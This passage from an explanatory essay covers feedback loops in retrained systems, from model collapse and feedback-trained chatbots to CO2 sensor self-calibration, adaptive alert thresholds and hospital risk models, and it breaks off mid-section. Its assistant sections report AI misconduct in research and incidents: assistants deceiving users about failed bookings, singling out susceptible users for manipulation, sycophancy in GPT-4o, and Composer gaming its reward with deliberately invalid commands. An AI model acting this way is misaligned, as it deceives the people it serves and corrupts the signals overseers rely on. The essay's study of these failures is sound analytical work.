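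The mathematics is clear in a simpler case, where each model fits a straight-line relation to noisy data. Take the first model's expected squared error as 1. If each generation sees only its predecessor's output, every round adds a full dose of new noise, and the error after *n* rounds is *n*. If the data accumulate, round *i* supplies only 1/*i* of the total, so its noise adds 1/*i*² to the squared error. The sum

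1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …

never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 rounds the error is 100 with replacement and about 1.63 with accumulation. *Context Collapse* (2026) strengthens the first half of this result, showing that with replacement the error grows without limit with probability one, not just on average.

The bound assumes that each round's noise is random and independent. If every generation erred in the same direction, the errors would add up as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which has no limit. The sum grows slowly, to about 5.2 after 100 rounds, much like the progress of Kloft and Laskov's attacker against a detector that keeps all its past data. So keeping old data slows a consistent bias but doesn't stop it. The result also assumes that the original data stay correct. If the world has changed, they keep the model fitted to outdated conditions.

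Even when a model's error is bounded, it can still increase. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the experiment with pictures of faces, accumulation greatly slowed the decline but did not stop it, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

More recent papers seem to disagree about how much real data is enough. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that even 1% makes a qualitative difference, while *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) cites evidence that small, fixed shares do not stop the collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small share of generated data can cause it. Part of the disagreement is probably about the meaning of "model collapse", for which Gerstgrasser and colleagues count at least four definitions. An amount of real data that keeps the error finite may be far too little to keep it low.

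In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) retrained four small programming models for five rounds on programs the models had written. Every model ended below its starting point, whichever of several filters they used. Qwen2.5-Coder initially solved 37% of the problems in a standard test. It ended at 4% with no filter and 10% when only programs that compiled could enter the training set. In a separate test, adding 5% of fresh, verified data did not help. A program can compile and still be wrong, which may be why the compiler check helped so little.

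### Losing the means to notice

The story-writing models got worse, but anyone with a set of real stories could still measure by how much. A decline is more dangerous when it also corrupts the signal that people would use to detect it.

Tent can raise a model's confidence while its accuracy falls. Similarly, *SynthSentry* (2026) describes how language models can stay fluent while becoming less factually accurate during collapse, so a reader who judges by the prose may not notice the decline.

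Song and colleagues observed the same problem in one version of their experiment, in which a model scored its own programs and trained on the top quarter. The scores rose over the rounds while correctness fell. By the fifth round, 32% of the programs that Qwen2.5-Coder selected would run, compared with 33% when it trained on everything. By that measure, its review had become no better than choosing at random. They also prove that if a reviewer gives the same score to everything the model is likely to write, training with the review is identical to training without it.

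However, self-review gave the best final score on the main test for three of the four models, ahead of the compiler check. It may have helped in round one even though it had stopped working as a filter by round five. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a model's approval of its own work can become meaningless than that self-review speeds up the decline.

Xing and colleagues found something similar when they asked the all-junk model to criticise its own reasoning and try again. It skipped fewer steps but made more errors than with no criticism. When a stronger outside model supplied the criticism, the damaged model improved, and after six rounds it skipped steps about as rarely as the original. But the outside model also had more knowledge, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the failure was due to the junk.

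An outside observer can sometimes detect that a model is collapsing. When Lim and colleagues ran ETA at the hard level, the concentration of its predictions correlated strongly with its accuracy, with a magnitude of 0.88. Other signs come too late. Press and colleagues found that a collapsing model's weights keep growing, but the growth became obvious only after the model had lost its accuracy.

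## Assistants trained on user feedback: simulations and incidents

If a model's approval of its own work can become meaningless, an obvious alternative is to ask its users for ratings. These cost the developer almost nothing and come from outside the model, but they aren't fully independent of it, because its answers affect who keeps giving ratings and what those people expect.

### From a rating to a new model

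*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a reward model on the heart emoji that people can attach to a chatbot's answer. Users put a heart on only about 0.1% of messages, so the team raised the share to 10% in a training set of one million examples. The assistant then wrote four answers to each prompt and learned from the one that the reward model rated most likely to earn a heart. Meta used other reward models in the same way for helpfulness and safety. Users' reactions to the updated assistant can train the next reward model.

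In a live test, a version trained with a small weight on hearts received 9.7% more of them than a version trained without them, and a version with three times that weight received 28% more. Both versions trained on hearts scored lower on the team's measures of helpfulness and safety, and helpfulness fell further in the one with the larger weight. The assistant's tone became more "bubbly". When the weight on hearts was too high, it began ending its answers with "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because people often use a heart to close a conversation on a friendly note. The reward model also gave lower scores to justified refusals, which rarely receive hearts.

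The standard can shift in three places in a loop like this. Badly served users can stop giving feedback, the users who stay can change what they expect, and the tests that developers use to approve a release can come to reflect the raters' preferences.

### Users who leave

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model what happens when a service retrains on data from whoever still uses it. For each group of users,

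next round's users = current users × share who stay + newcomers,

and the share who stay falls as the model serves the group worse.

Suppose an assistant has a single setting, from 0 for brief answers to 1 for thorough ones. Of its first 1,000 users, 600 want 0 and 400 want 1. A user's satisfaction is 1 minus the squared distance between the setting and what the user wants, and it is also the chance that the user stays. The developer chooses the setting that maximises average satisfaction. That setting equals the share of users who want thorough answers. Each round, 50 new users of each kind arrive and the developer chooses again.

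| Round | Want brief answers | Want thorough answers | Setting | Satisfaction of those who want thorough answers | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 400 | 0.40 | 64% | 76% |
| 2 | 554 | 306 | 0.36 | 59% | 77% |
| 3 | 534 | 229 | 0.30 | 51% | 79% |
| 4 | 536 | 167 | 0.24 | 42% | 82% |
| 5 | 556 | 120 | 0.18 | 32% | 85% |
| 6 | 588 | 89 | 0.13 | 25% | 89% |

Average satisfaction rises every round, partly because the unhappiest people have left. Each new setting also beats the previous one in a fair test on current users. In round 6, the new setting satisfies 89% of them, while the original setting would satisfy 81%. But among the original 1,000 users, the new setting would satisfy 69% and the original 76%. A developer could find this out from a saved sample of the first users' requests, but not from the current ratings alone.

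The total number of users falls by about a third at first, which is a warning sign. But the satisfied group keeps growing, and by round 14 the service has more users than it started with, about 94% of whom want brief answers.

This can happen even when the groups start out the same size. In one simulation by Hashimoto and colleagues, a classifier at first served two equally large groups about equally well. One group then lost slightly more users because of chance differences in accuracy, and retraining made the classifier favour the other group. In most runs, accuracy for the group that lost more users dropped rapidly after about 300 rounds.

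The proposed remedy trains for the worst-served users instead of the average by giving extra weight to the examples with the largest errors. This doesn't require knowing who belongs to which group. In the simulation, it kept accuracy at about 80%. In the example above, a setting of 0.5 would give both groups the same satisfaction, 75%, and lower the first round's average by only one point.

They also tested the remedy on an autocomplete keyboard with 1,000 crowd workers, who retyped tweets written in either African-American English or Standard American English. The researchers used the workers' answers to simulate how the two groups of users would grow or shrink. With the remedy, median satisfaction in the minority group rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would keep using the keyboard rose from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for the other group. The retention figures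 are based on what workers said they would do, because the study did not observe whether people kept using the keyboard. The remedy also cannot easily distinguish a badly served minority from people who deliberately feed the system bad data, because both produce large errors. And it needs some data from the people it protects, so it cannot help a group that has left entirely and has no newcomers.

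### Users whose standards change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops the usual training assumption that a person's preferences stay fixed. In its model, the reward for an action depends on the person's "cognitive state" (their preferences, beliefs and emotions), which the system's actions can change. The person may then value the same action differently in two states, and someone has to decide which valuation counts.

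In their main example, a system can either show conspiracy theories to a man, Bob, or do nothing. Bob initially values seeing one at −100. One exposure makes him a believer, and he then values each further one at +100. Ten exposures score −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 points if Bob rates each one as it happens, but −1,000 by his original preferences. If doing nothing is worth zero, a system that maximises ratings as they come in will convert Bob whenever it plans more than two steps ahead.

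Using Bob's original preferences would protect him in this case. But if the developer doesn't ask for his preferences until he has become a believer, the system will act to keep him one. Carroll and colleagues point out that retraining the reward model periodically may not help, because Bob would ask for more of the same. This is the closest formal counterpart to a moving baseline in a feedback-trained assistant, because each new reward model correctly learns what Bob wants now but keeps no record that he once wanted the opposite.

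They compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement counts, and find a weakness in each.

| Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Can reward turning people into someone easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Ignores every earlier objection to being changed |
| The person's at the start | Can lock in old preferences and make the later person miserable |
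| What the person would have thought without the system | Can't help people improve on that, and can still reward harmful influence |
| The person's at each moment, with all influence forbidden | Often permits nothing but inaction |
| The person's at each moment, looking one step ahead | Still rewards quick influence, and limits what the system can do |
| One judgement chosen as the correct one | Someone must choose it |
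| Every judgement the person could come to hold, none of which may rate the result below inaction | Often permits nothing but inaction |

Planning over a shorter period doesn't remove the problem. A system that plans further ahead rates Bob's conversion highest, but one that plans only one step ahead rates clickbait highest, because clickbait raises engagement immediately and reduces trust later.

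The mathematics doesn't determine which rule is right. The same numbers could also describe a teacher who wins over a reluctant pupil, and most people would then want the system to act. As with the worn pumps and the changed mountings, the answer has to come from outside the data. The model also shows only what a system has an incentive to do, not that a chatbot could change a real person as easily as Bob is changed in the model.

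People's standards can also shift without anyone trying to change them. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, studied 2.18 billion tweets from the United States. People tweeted more about the weather when it was unusual for the place and season. But they no longer remarked on unusual cold after more than five consecutive years of it, and unusual heat seemed to lose its novelty even faster. The pattern suggests that people judge what weather is normal by what they experienced between two and eight years earlier.

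Moore and colleagues also measured the mood of tweets that did not mention the weather. Their mood still worsened in extreme temperatures after five to ten years of exposure, so people had stopped remarking on the weather without becoming comfortable in it. When the researchers applied this baseline to high-emissions climate projections, an average of 26% of years this century were cooler than people would expect, despite large warming.

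People who rate chatbots may behave the same way, but this is an inference. If they do, complaints about a worsening assistant could fade while the harm continues. The two-year lag suggests that long-standing users would still notice a decline over a few months because they would remember the better version, but new users would have no earlier version to compare it with.

### Tests used for release

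Han and colleagues found that their heart predictor also forecast users' reactions to new models well. Across ten model versions, its average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in hearts. They therefore propose using it to block releases that users would like less, alongside separate checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

Such a test can catch an unpopular model, but a model that had become popular for a bad reason would pass. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how reward models learn from raters to give higher scores to answers that mirror the user's views. If the team uses the same reward model to train the assistant and to decide whether to release it, the test has the same fault it is supposed to detect. If the team later retrains the reward model on newer user reactions, the release standard changes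 with those reactions.

*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes predicting several kinds of user behaviour over several time spans instead of a single reaction. A developer could then see which behaviour an exploit was inflating and penalise it.

### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used language models to simulate users, since researchers can't ethically train an assistant to exploit real people. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. In each round, it talked with simulated users, who gave its answers a thumbs up or down. Training then made approved answers more likely and disapproved ones less likely.

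The conversations covered four situations in which a harmful answer could please the user. Some users wanted support for a destructive habit. Others were wondering whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Others asked political questions that revealed their own views. The rest wanted to book a ticket and couldn't see that the booking tool was broken.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. The assistant encouraged drug use and theft, left out the risks of harmful choices, agreed with extreme political views, and told users that failed bookings had gone through. Gemma-2 models, including one more than three times as large, also became more harmful.

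In the conversations about destructive habits, the researchers then made only a small share of users susceptible. These users rewarded encouragement of their habits, while the rest rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the assistant learned to identify them from their descriptions and encourage their habits, while still advising everyone else properly. At that share, a reviewer reading 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user.

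Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. The first, mixing standard safety examples into the training data, barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the data. The second, using another language model to remove harmful conversations before training, often helped, but no version of the filter was best in every setting. It backfired in the booking task, where the assistant stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead talked users out of travelling, which the filter was less likely to catch. In the political and destructive-habit conversations, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the assistant learned the behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

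Published tests for flattery and toxicity often showed no change after the harmful training. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores were indistinguishable from the original model's. Adding safety examples improved the scores even though the assistant still encouraged destructive habits. The tests provided a fixed reference for comparison, but they did not include the conversations in which the assistant's behaviour had changed. A language model could recognise the more blatant behaviour when it read conversations like those used in training. Outside testers usually don't have such conversations, though developers do.

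The assistant found and exploited mistakes in the simulated users' standards, which never changed. The experiment therefore shows that stable raters would not be enough to prevent harm, but it does not show a system learning deterioration as normal. How often real users would reward such answers is uncertain. In one setup, which Williams and colleagues themselves call unrealistic, users try something harmful and then rate the assistant more highly because they enjoyed it.

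### Agents that learn from their own memory

An assistant can also learn from feedback without changing its weights, by storing past conversations and consulting them later. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested this and several other ways that agents (models that carry out tasks with some independence) modify themselves. They call the harmful results "misevolution".

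One coding agent saved summaries of the strategies it had used on ordinary programming problems so it could refer to them later. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this and 54.4% after three rounds, while the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. When the researchers told the agent to treat its memories as references and not as rules, the refusal rate rose only to 66.9%.

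Shao and colleagues also gave seven leading models invented histories of customer service, sales, medical and financial work, in which certain actions had earned good ratings. Several models, including GPT-5, repeated those actions in more than 60% of cases even when they were wrong for the new customer. One medical agent suggested deep breathing to someone who had been shot. Without the histories, none of the models gave an unsafe answer. The researchers wrote the histories to elicit this behavior, so the 60% figure is weak evidence of how often it would happen in ordinary use.

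The most relevant test for slow change ran for 100 rounds of simulated customer service. The agent's answers stayed about as safe as before until round 60, when they were much worse. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and then began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. The researchers tested it only every ten rounds, with ten questions each time, so the collapse may have taken several rounds, but it had an identifiable trigger.

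Models that retrained on tasks they had set themselves deteriorated differently. In two that the researchers checked every ten steps for 200 steps, safety declined gradually. An operator who finds the memory of the refund can delete it, but there is no comparable entry to delete when many small updates have each done a little damage. Extra safety training raised one such model's safety score only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original score.

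### GPT-4o in April 2025

The best-documented failure of a deployed assistant developed much faster than the cases above. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on Friday 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

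The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. In some cases ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

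Before release, OpenAI's standard tests of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured flattery. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, though they were mostly concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and user response, and released the update.

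Afterwards, it added tests for flattery to its release process and said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before release.

This fault appeared suddenly, in a single update. Many users could compare the new version with the one they had used days earlier, and OpenAI still had the old model. None of these advantages would exist if flattery had grown a little with each update over several years. Restoring the previous version also does not show whether that version was more flattering than the ones before it. OpenAI writes that it had been discussing the risk of flattery in GPT-4o "for a while", so a slower change may also have been under way.

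### Composer's five-hour updates

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, runs a much faster loop. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain how it retrains its coding model, Composer, on what users do with the model's work. Each cycle turns billions of tokens from users' sessions into rewards, updates the weights, and tests the new version for significant regressions. The company can release a version as often as every five hours, or up to about 1,750 times a year. (A check for significant regressions could still let through a small loss each time.)

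The company releases versions quickly because the training method works best when it learns from reactions to the current version, so each version has to be released to collect suitable data for the next. Cursor did the same with its autocomplete model, for which releasing a version and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

In a live comparison, the share of the retrained Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. But through the feedback loop, Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores.

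One incident involved tool calls, the commands a model uses to read files or run programs. Cursor had been discarding training examples in which its model, Composer, issued invalid commands. Suppose Composer has a 20% chance of completing a task, and it earns 1 point if it succeeds and loses 1 if it fails. Trying is then worth −0.6 points on average, while an invalid command is worth 0 because the example is discarded. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

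The other exploit looked more like good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so the model could avoid a penalty by asking a question instead of making a risky edit. Asking is often right when a request is unclear, but the reward never discouraged it, and the share of replies with edits began to fall. Cursor noticed this through its monitoring and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues say the rate would otherwise have dropped sharply.

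This case is closer to slow absorption than the GPT-4o case was, because the behaviour built up through the ordinary updates and any single question could have been reasonable. A simple count of edits revealed the behaviour, and that count did not depend on whether the reward was right.

Jackson and colleagues argue that exploits are easier to catch with real users than in simulations, because people with work to do are less forgiving, and each exploit becomes "a bug report". This is plausible for code that fails immediately, but less convincing for code that works at first and is hard to maintain later, since a user may keep it and so reward it. Users who give up on Composer also stop contributing data, as in the retention model.

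### A habit that grew over several models

The clearest 2026 case of gradual change is ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in its metaphors, which began with GPT-5.1 in November 2025. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* contrasts this with ordinary faults, which show up as a sudden change in a test score. The goblins "crept in subtly", and one goblin in a single answer could be charming.

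The goblin habit came from a reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which happened to favour metaphors with creatures in them. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that this personality produced 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of goblin mentions. It therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The other third of the mentions appeared in responses to users who had not chosen the personality. According to The Deep Feed (2026), the habit spread when the models' own answers entered later training data, and the next model learned goblins as part of a normal answer. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 still showed the habit in early testing.

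In this case the baseline did shift, over several models and about half a year. The cause was a reward that OpenAI had designed, not a drift in users' ratings, and the result was harmless. It was also easy to count once someone thought to search for the word. A gradual increase in agreeing with users would be harder to measure because there would be no single word to search for.

There is some evidence of that kind of increase. Vladimir Gubailovsky reports in the Russian magazine *TechInsider* that Stanford researchers followed known weaknesses of language models over several years. Nearly half disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but three got worse, including the tendency to agree with the user.

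User ratings may not be the main cause of flattery. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured flattery at each stage of training in several fully open models. Most of it came from the initial training on text and from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. Training on people's preferences played a secondary part. This is good evidence that ratings don't cause all flattery, but it doesn't rule out a slow feedback loop across generations of models. As the goblin case showed, a habit that a reward creates in one model can pass to the next through the example answers used to train it. A study of the second model alone would trace the habit to supervised fine-tuning.

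## Records of deployed sensors, monitoring software and hospital models

Self-adjusting systems much simpler than a chat assistant have run in offices and data centres for years. Their makers publish the adjustment rules and often state which changes those rules will hide.

### Carbon dioxide sensors

Many buildings control their ventilation with sensors that measure carbon dioxide, which builds up indoors as people breathe. These sensors drift with age, and most owners never recalibrate them. The sensor maker Senseair corrects for this drift with a method called automatic baseline correction. The sensor stores its lowest reading over eight days. The method relies on the room having been empty at that time, with its air back at the outdoor level of 400 parts per million (ppm). If the lowest reading was 420 ppm, the software gradually shifts later readings down by 20 ppm.

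If the room is never empty, the correction creates an error. CO2Meter's *CO2 Sensor ABC Calibration Explained* gives default settings of a 180-hour window and a maximum change of 30 ppm. A manual from Vector Controls (2017) gives a similar limit, about 30 ppm a week. Suppose the CO2 level in a hospital ward never falls below 700 ppm. The software lowers the readings by 30 ppm every seven and a half days, and after 75 days the sensor shows 400 ppm when the true level is 700. A fan set to start at 1,000 ppm then doesn't start until the true level reaches 1,300.

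Slow deterioration has the same effect in a room that does empty at night. If a duct gradually clogs and the overnight low rises by 5 ppm a week, the correction keeps up because it can move six times as fast. After a year the overnight low is 260 ppm higher, but the sensor still shows it as about 400 ppm.

A rising overnight low could come from an ageing sensor or a badly ventilated room, and the readings alone aren't enough to tell which. The software always treats the rise as sensor error. In an ordinary office that is usually right, and the correction helps considerably. Sensirion, another manufacturer, says that with self-correction on, five years of use typically adds an error of 5 ppm plus 0.5% of the reading to its SCD4x sensors. That is 10 ppm at a reading of 1,000, compared with 300 ppm in the hospital ward. Senseair recommends switching the correction off in constantly occupied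 spaces and greenhouses, but the owner then needs to recalibrate the sensor every two to three years.

Manufacturers differ in how much they leave to the installer. Sentera tells installers to disable the correction in hospital rooms and security offices. Sensirion turns self-correction off by default on its older SCD30 sensor. BAPI's sensors make a correction only if the level fell to 400 ppm for at least an hour on three of the past 14 days. This should protect a ward where the level never gets near 400 ppm. But the check relies on the sensor's own readings, so a sensor that already reads far too low could pass it in stale air.

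The assumed outdoor level is out of date. An application note from the chipmaker Infineon, *Forced compensation scheme and automatic baseline offset correction* (2025), still uses 400 ppm. DigiKey's *ABC Logic™ Operation* puts real background levels between 400 and 450 ppm, depending on location, and describes variations over time as mostly temporary or cyclic, leaving out the worldwide rise of 2 to 3 ppm a year. Over the 15-year life that Senseair promises, a self-correcting sensor would miss 30 to 45 ppm of that rise. Senseair argues that an error in the outdoor level doesn't matter for ventilation, which depends on the difference between indoor and outdoor air. That is reasonable for controlling ventilation, but the error still matters to anyone who wants to know the actual concentration.

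### Monitoring software with learned thresholds

Companies that run online services use monitoring software to track thousands of measurements, such as response times and error rates. There are too many to set a sensible alarm limit for each by hand, so the software learns the limits from recent data.

Microsoft's Azure Monitor offers alerts with "dynamic thresholds", which are calculated from the last ten days of data. Microsoft warns in its documentation that "slow behavior changes probably won't trigger an alert." The same page does not suggest a companion alert to catch such changes. Microsoft does exclude some measurements from dynamic thresholds, including used storage space, which tends to grow slowly until no free space is left.

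Microsoft's *Generally available* (2022) reports that long outages used to distort the learned limits for some time afterwards, and announces software that recognises prolonged outages and removes them from the training data. But the software would probably never recognise a service that slows down a little each week as an outage, so that service's data would stay in.

Dynatrace's *Auto-adaptive thresholds for anomaly detection* gives the formula that the company's monitoring software uses to set alarm limits. The software recalculates each limit daily from the previous seven days of readings. It takes the level that 99% of the minute-by-minute readings stayed below and adds a multiple of their usual spread. By default, it raises an alarm when readings exceed the limit in three minutes out of five. If a service's response time grew by 1% a day, it would double in ten weeks. On any given day,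 though, it would be only about 4% above the previous week's average, which is usually less than the ordinary variation from minute to minute.

Dynatrace's *Best practices for avoiding overalerting* (2026) recommends a fixed limit for anything with a hard ceiling, such as processor load or disk space, because the baseline then can't drift past it. It recommends an adaptive limit for response times across many services and for gradual drift generally. The adaptive limit suits a company whose main problem is false alarms, but it is also the method most likely to learn gradual drift as normal.

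Datadog's *Anomaly Monitor* offers the operator a choice of three algorithms. In its example of an hour-long fault, two of them soon "behave as if the anomaly is the new normal". One of the two then flags the return to the original level as an anomaly, much as the pump monitor sounded its first alarm when a mechanic fitted a new bearing. Datadog recommends the third, called "robust", when a measurement should be stable and slow shifts count as faults, which the operator has to decide because the data can't show it. But Datadog's seasonal algorithms, including "robust", use at most six weeks of history, so a decline over a year could still shift the baseline.

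Splunk's *Create adaptive KPI thresholds in ITSI* describes recalculating thresholds nightly as a way to keep changed behaviour from triggering false alerts. None of these companies publishes how often its learned limits have hidden a real decline.

Monitoring software can also start treating a problem as normal after alerting staff to it. Dynatrace long offered a feature that muted alerts once they had become frequent. In *Frequent issues*, a thread on the company's user forum, one customer describes a minor problem that began at night and was left until morning. Within two hours the software had classed it as frequent, and when it became serious during the day, nobody received an alert. Another customer writes that several muted problems escalated and caused damage, and that staff learned about the muting only when they investigated. But when one team turned the feature off, it received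 a flood of alerts within minutes and turned the feature back on by morning.

Dynatrace is now phasing out frequent issue detection. Its *Transition from frequent issue detection* (2026) acknowledges that the feature muted alerts "without notice" and that customers could not control it for individual machines. The company plans to make each source of alerts more accurate instead.

### Hospital models that prevent what they predict

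A carbon dioxide sensor with a wrong baseline can change the air it measures, because its readings control the fan. Hospital models are meant to change the outcomes they predict. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that forecasts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis, which doctors may then prevent with fluids and hydrocortisone. When they do, the model looks less accurate because the event it forecast doesn't happen, as with prevented heart attacks.

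An invented example shows what retraining does next. Each year a hospital sees 1,000 patients with sepsis, of whom 200 have a certain warning sign. Without early treatment, 80 of those 200 go into shock, as do 40 of the other 800. The hospital deploys a model that alerts doctors when a patient's estimated risk of shock is above 20%. Doctors then treat all 200 patients with the sign early, which prevents 60 of the 80 cases of shock.

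| | Before the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the sign who go into shock | 80 of 200 (40%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Other patients who go into shock | 40 of 800 (5%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
| Total | 120 | 60 |
| Share of all shocks among patients with the sign | 67% | 33% |

The model has halved the number of shocks, but its measured performance has become much worse. Only 10% of its alerts now precede a shock, and it seems to miss two thirds of all cases. If the hospital retrains it on the new records, it will assign the sign a 10% risk, which is below the alert limit. The alerts will then stop, doctors will no longer treat these patients early, and 120 patients will go into shock the next year.

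Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) argued that the more effective a model and the treatment it prompts are, the faster the model will appear to degrade. They warned that refitting the model to new data may not be the best response, and recommended building the treatments into the model.

The best-known test is a simulation by Vaid, Sawant and colleagues in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023). They used records of 130,000 critical care admissions at two health systems and simulated doctors acting on predictions of death and acute kidney injury. HealthDay (2023) reports that the model for predicting death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after retraining. Specificity here is the share of survivors whom the model correctly leaves unflagged, so the retrained model gave more false alarms.

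One model can also spoil the data for another. Vaid and colleagues simulated hospitals that introduced a second model after the first, or ran two at once. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that the models impaired both their own function and that of others. If a kidney model prompts treatment that also saves lives, a model that predicts deaths will learn from patients whose risk that treatment has already changed. None of the updating methods the researchers tried worked in every case. In a statement from Mount Sinai, Vaid recommends that hospitals track which patients a model's predictions have affected.

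In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated how misleading the records become when the model has not changed. When the share of patients receiving treatment rose by 16 percentage points, the model's apparent sensitivity (the share of true cases it flags) was off by about 40% of its true value, and the apparent share of alerts that were correct was off by about 65%.

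They propose estimating how many cases the extra treatment prevented and adding them back. In the sepsis example, doctors treated 200 more patients than before, and each treatment lowered the patient's risk of shock by 30 percentage points, so the extra treatment prevented 60 cases. Adding these to the 20 that occurred gives 80 out of 200, which is the original 40%. A model retrained on that figure would keep raising alerts.

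The correction worked well in their simulations, but it requires an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect. Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate rests on the untestable assumption that the hospital has recorded every factor that affects both who gets treated and who falls ill. They expect the treatment's effect to stay fairly constant. If the treatment became less effective, the correction could hide the change. Suppose it came to prevent only half of the shocks, so that 40 of the 200 patients had one. A hospital that still added back 60 cases would put the untreated risk at 50% and could wrongly conclude that its patients were sicker.

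Ansari and colleagues argue that giving the model a variable for whether the patient received treatment can make things worse. Doctors mostly treat patients who are already in danger, so an ordinary model may learn that treatment is a sign of higher risk.

Retraining works well for some hospital models. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested models that use emergency triage records to predict which patients will be admitted. Over six years of records, retraining every six months raised the AUC from 0.875 to 0.893. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* found that the average gap between predicted risks and actual admission rates was 3.1 percentage points with weekly retraining and 5.2 without retraining.

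These results don't contradict the sepsis example. Both studies replayed past records, so the predictions could not affect who was admitted. Even in live use, a forecast that helps managers find beds would not necessarily change which children are ill enough to need one. Retraining is dangerous when someone acts on the prediction to change the outcome. However, the evidence for that danger also comes from simulations, in which the researchers chose how often doctors act and how well the treatment works. The simulations show that the loop can do serious damage, but not how often it has done so in real hospitals.

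### Where repeated retraining settles

Predictions that change what they predict are studied under the name performative prediction, from a framework that Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) distinguish self-fulfilling predictions from self-negating ones. A model that denies treatment to patients with poor prospects can fulfil its own predictions. The sepsis model is an example of the self-negating kind. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also point out that such effects often appear as distribution shift, so an engineer may mistake a change caused by the model for an independent change in the world.

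In the sepsis example, retraining switched the alerts off completely. Suppose instead that doctors respond by degrees. The share of patients with the warning sign whom they treat rises in proportion to the predicted risk *q*, and reaches 100% when *q* is 40%. As before, treatment prevents three quarters of shocks. The actual risk is then

0.40 − 0.75*q*.

The first model, trained on untreated patients, predicts a 40% risk of shock. Doctors treat everyone and the actual risk falls to 10%, so the second model predicts 10%. Doctors then treat only a quarter of the patients, and the risk rises to 32.5%. Later versions predict 32.5%, 15.6%, 28.3% and 18.8%, and the predictions eventually settle at 22.9%. Further retraining doesn't change them, because 22.9% of the patients then go into shock.

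Perdomo and colleagues call this a performatively stable point: the model is the best possible fit to the data that its own use produces. They proved that repeated retraining reaches one if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the most that the data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. β measures how strongly a change in the data alters the slope of the loss, which is the score that training minimises, and γ measures how sharply the loss curves upward around its lowest point. For squared error, β and γ are equal, so the condition is simply ε < 1. In the example ε is 0.75. (The theorem needs a loss with a single, well-curved minimum, which large neural networks generally lack.)

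The condition can fail if doctors respond more strongly. Suppose they treat everyone once the predicted risk reaches 25%, and proportionately fewer below that. The actual risk is then 0.40 − 1.2*q* for predictions *q* up to 25%, and retraining never settles. A prediction of 10% leads to an actual risk of 28%, and a prediction of 28% brings it back to 10%, so every second version of the model badly underestimates the risk.

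*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining converges in more cases when it also uses data from earlier rounds. If the hospital trains each new version on the last two years' records, weighted equally, the predictions stop swinging and settle at about 18%.

But a model that settles can still do poorly, by its own standard or by the patients'. The table again uses the milder response, in which the share of patients treated reaches 100% at a prediction of 40%.

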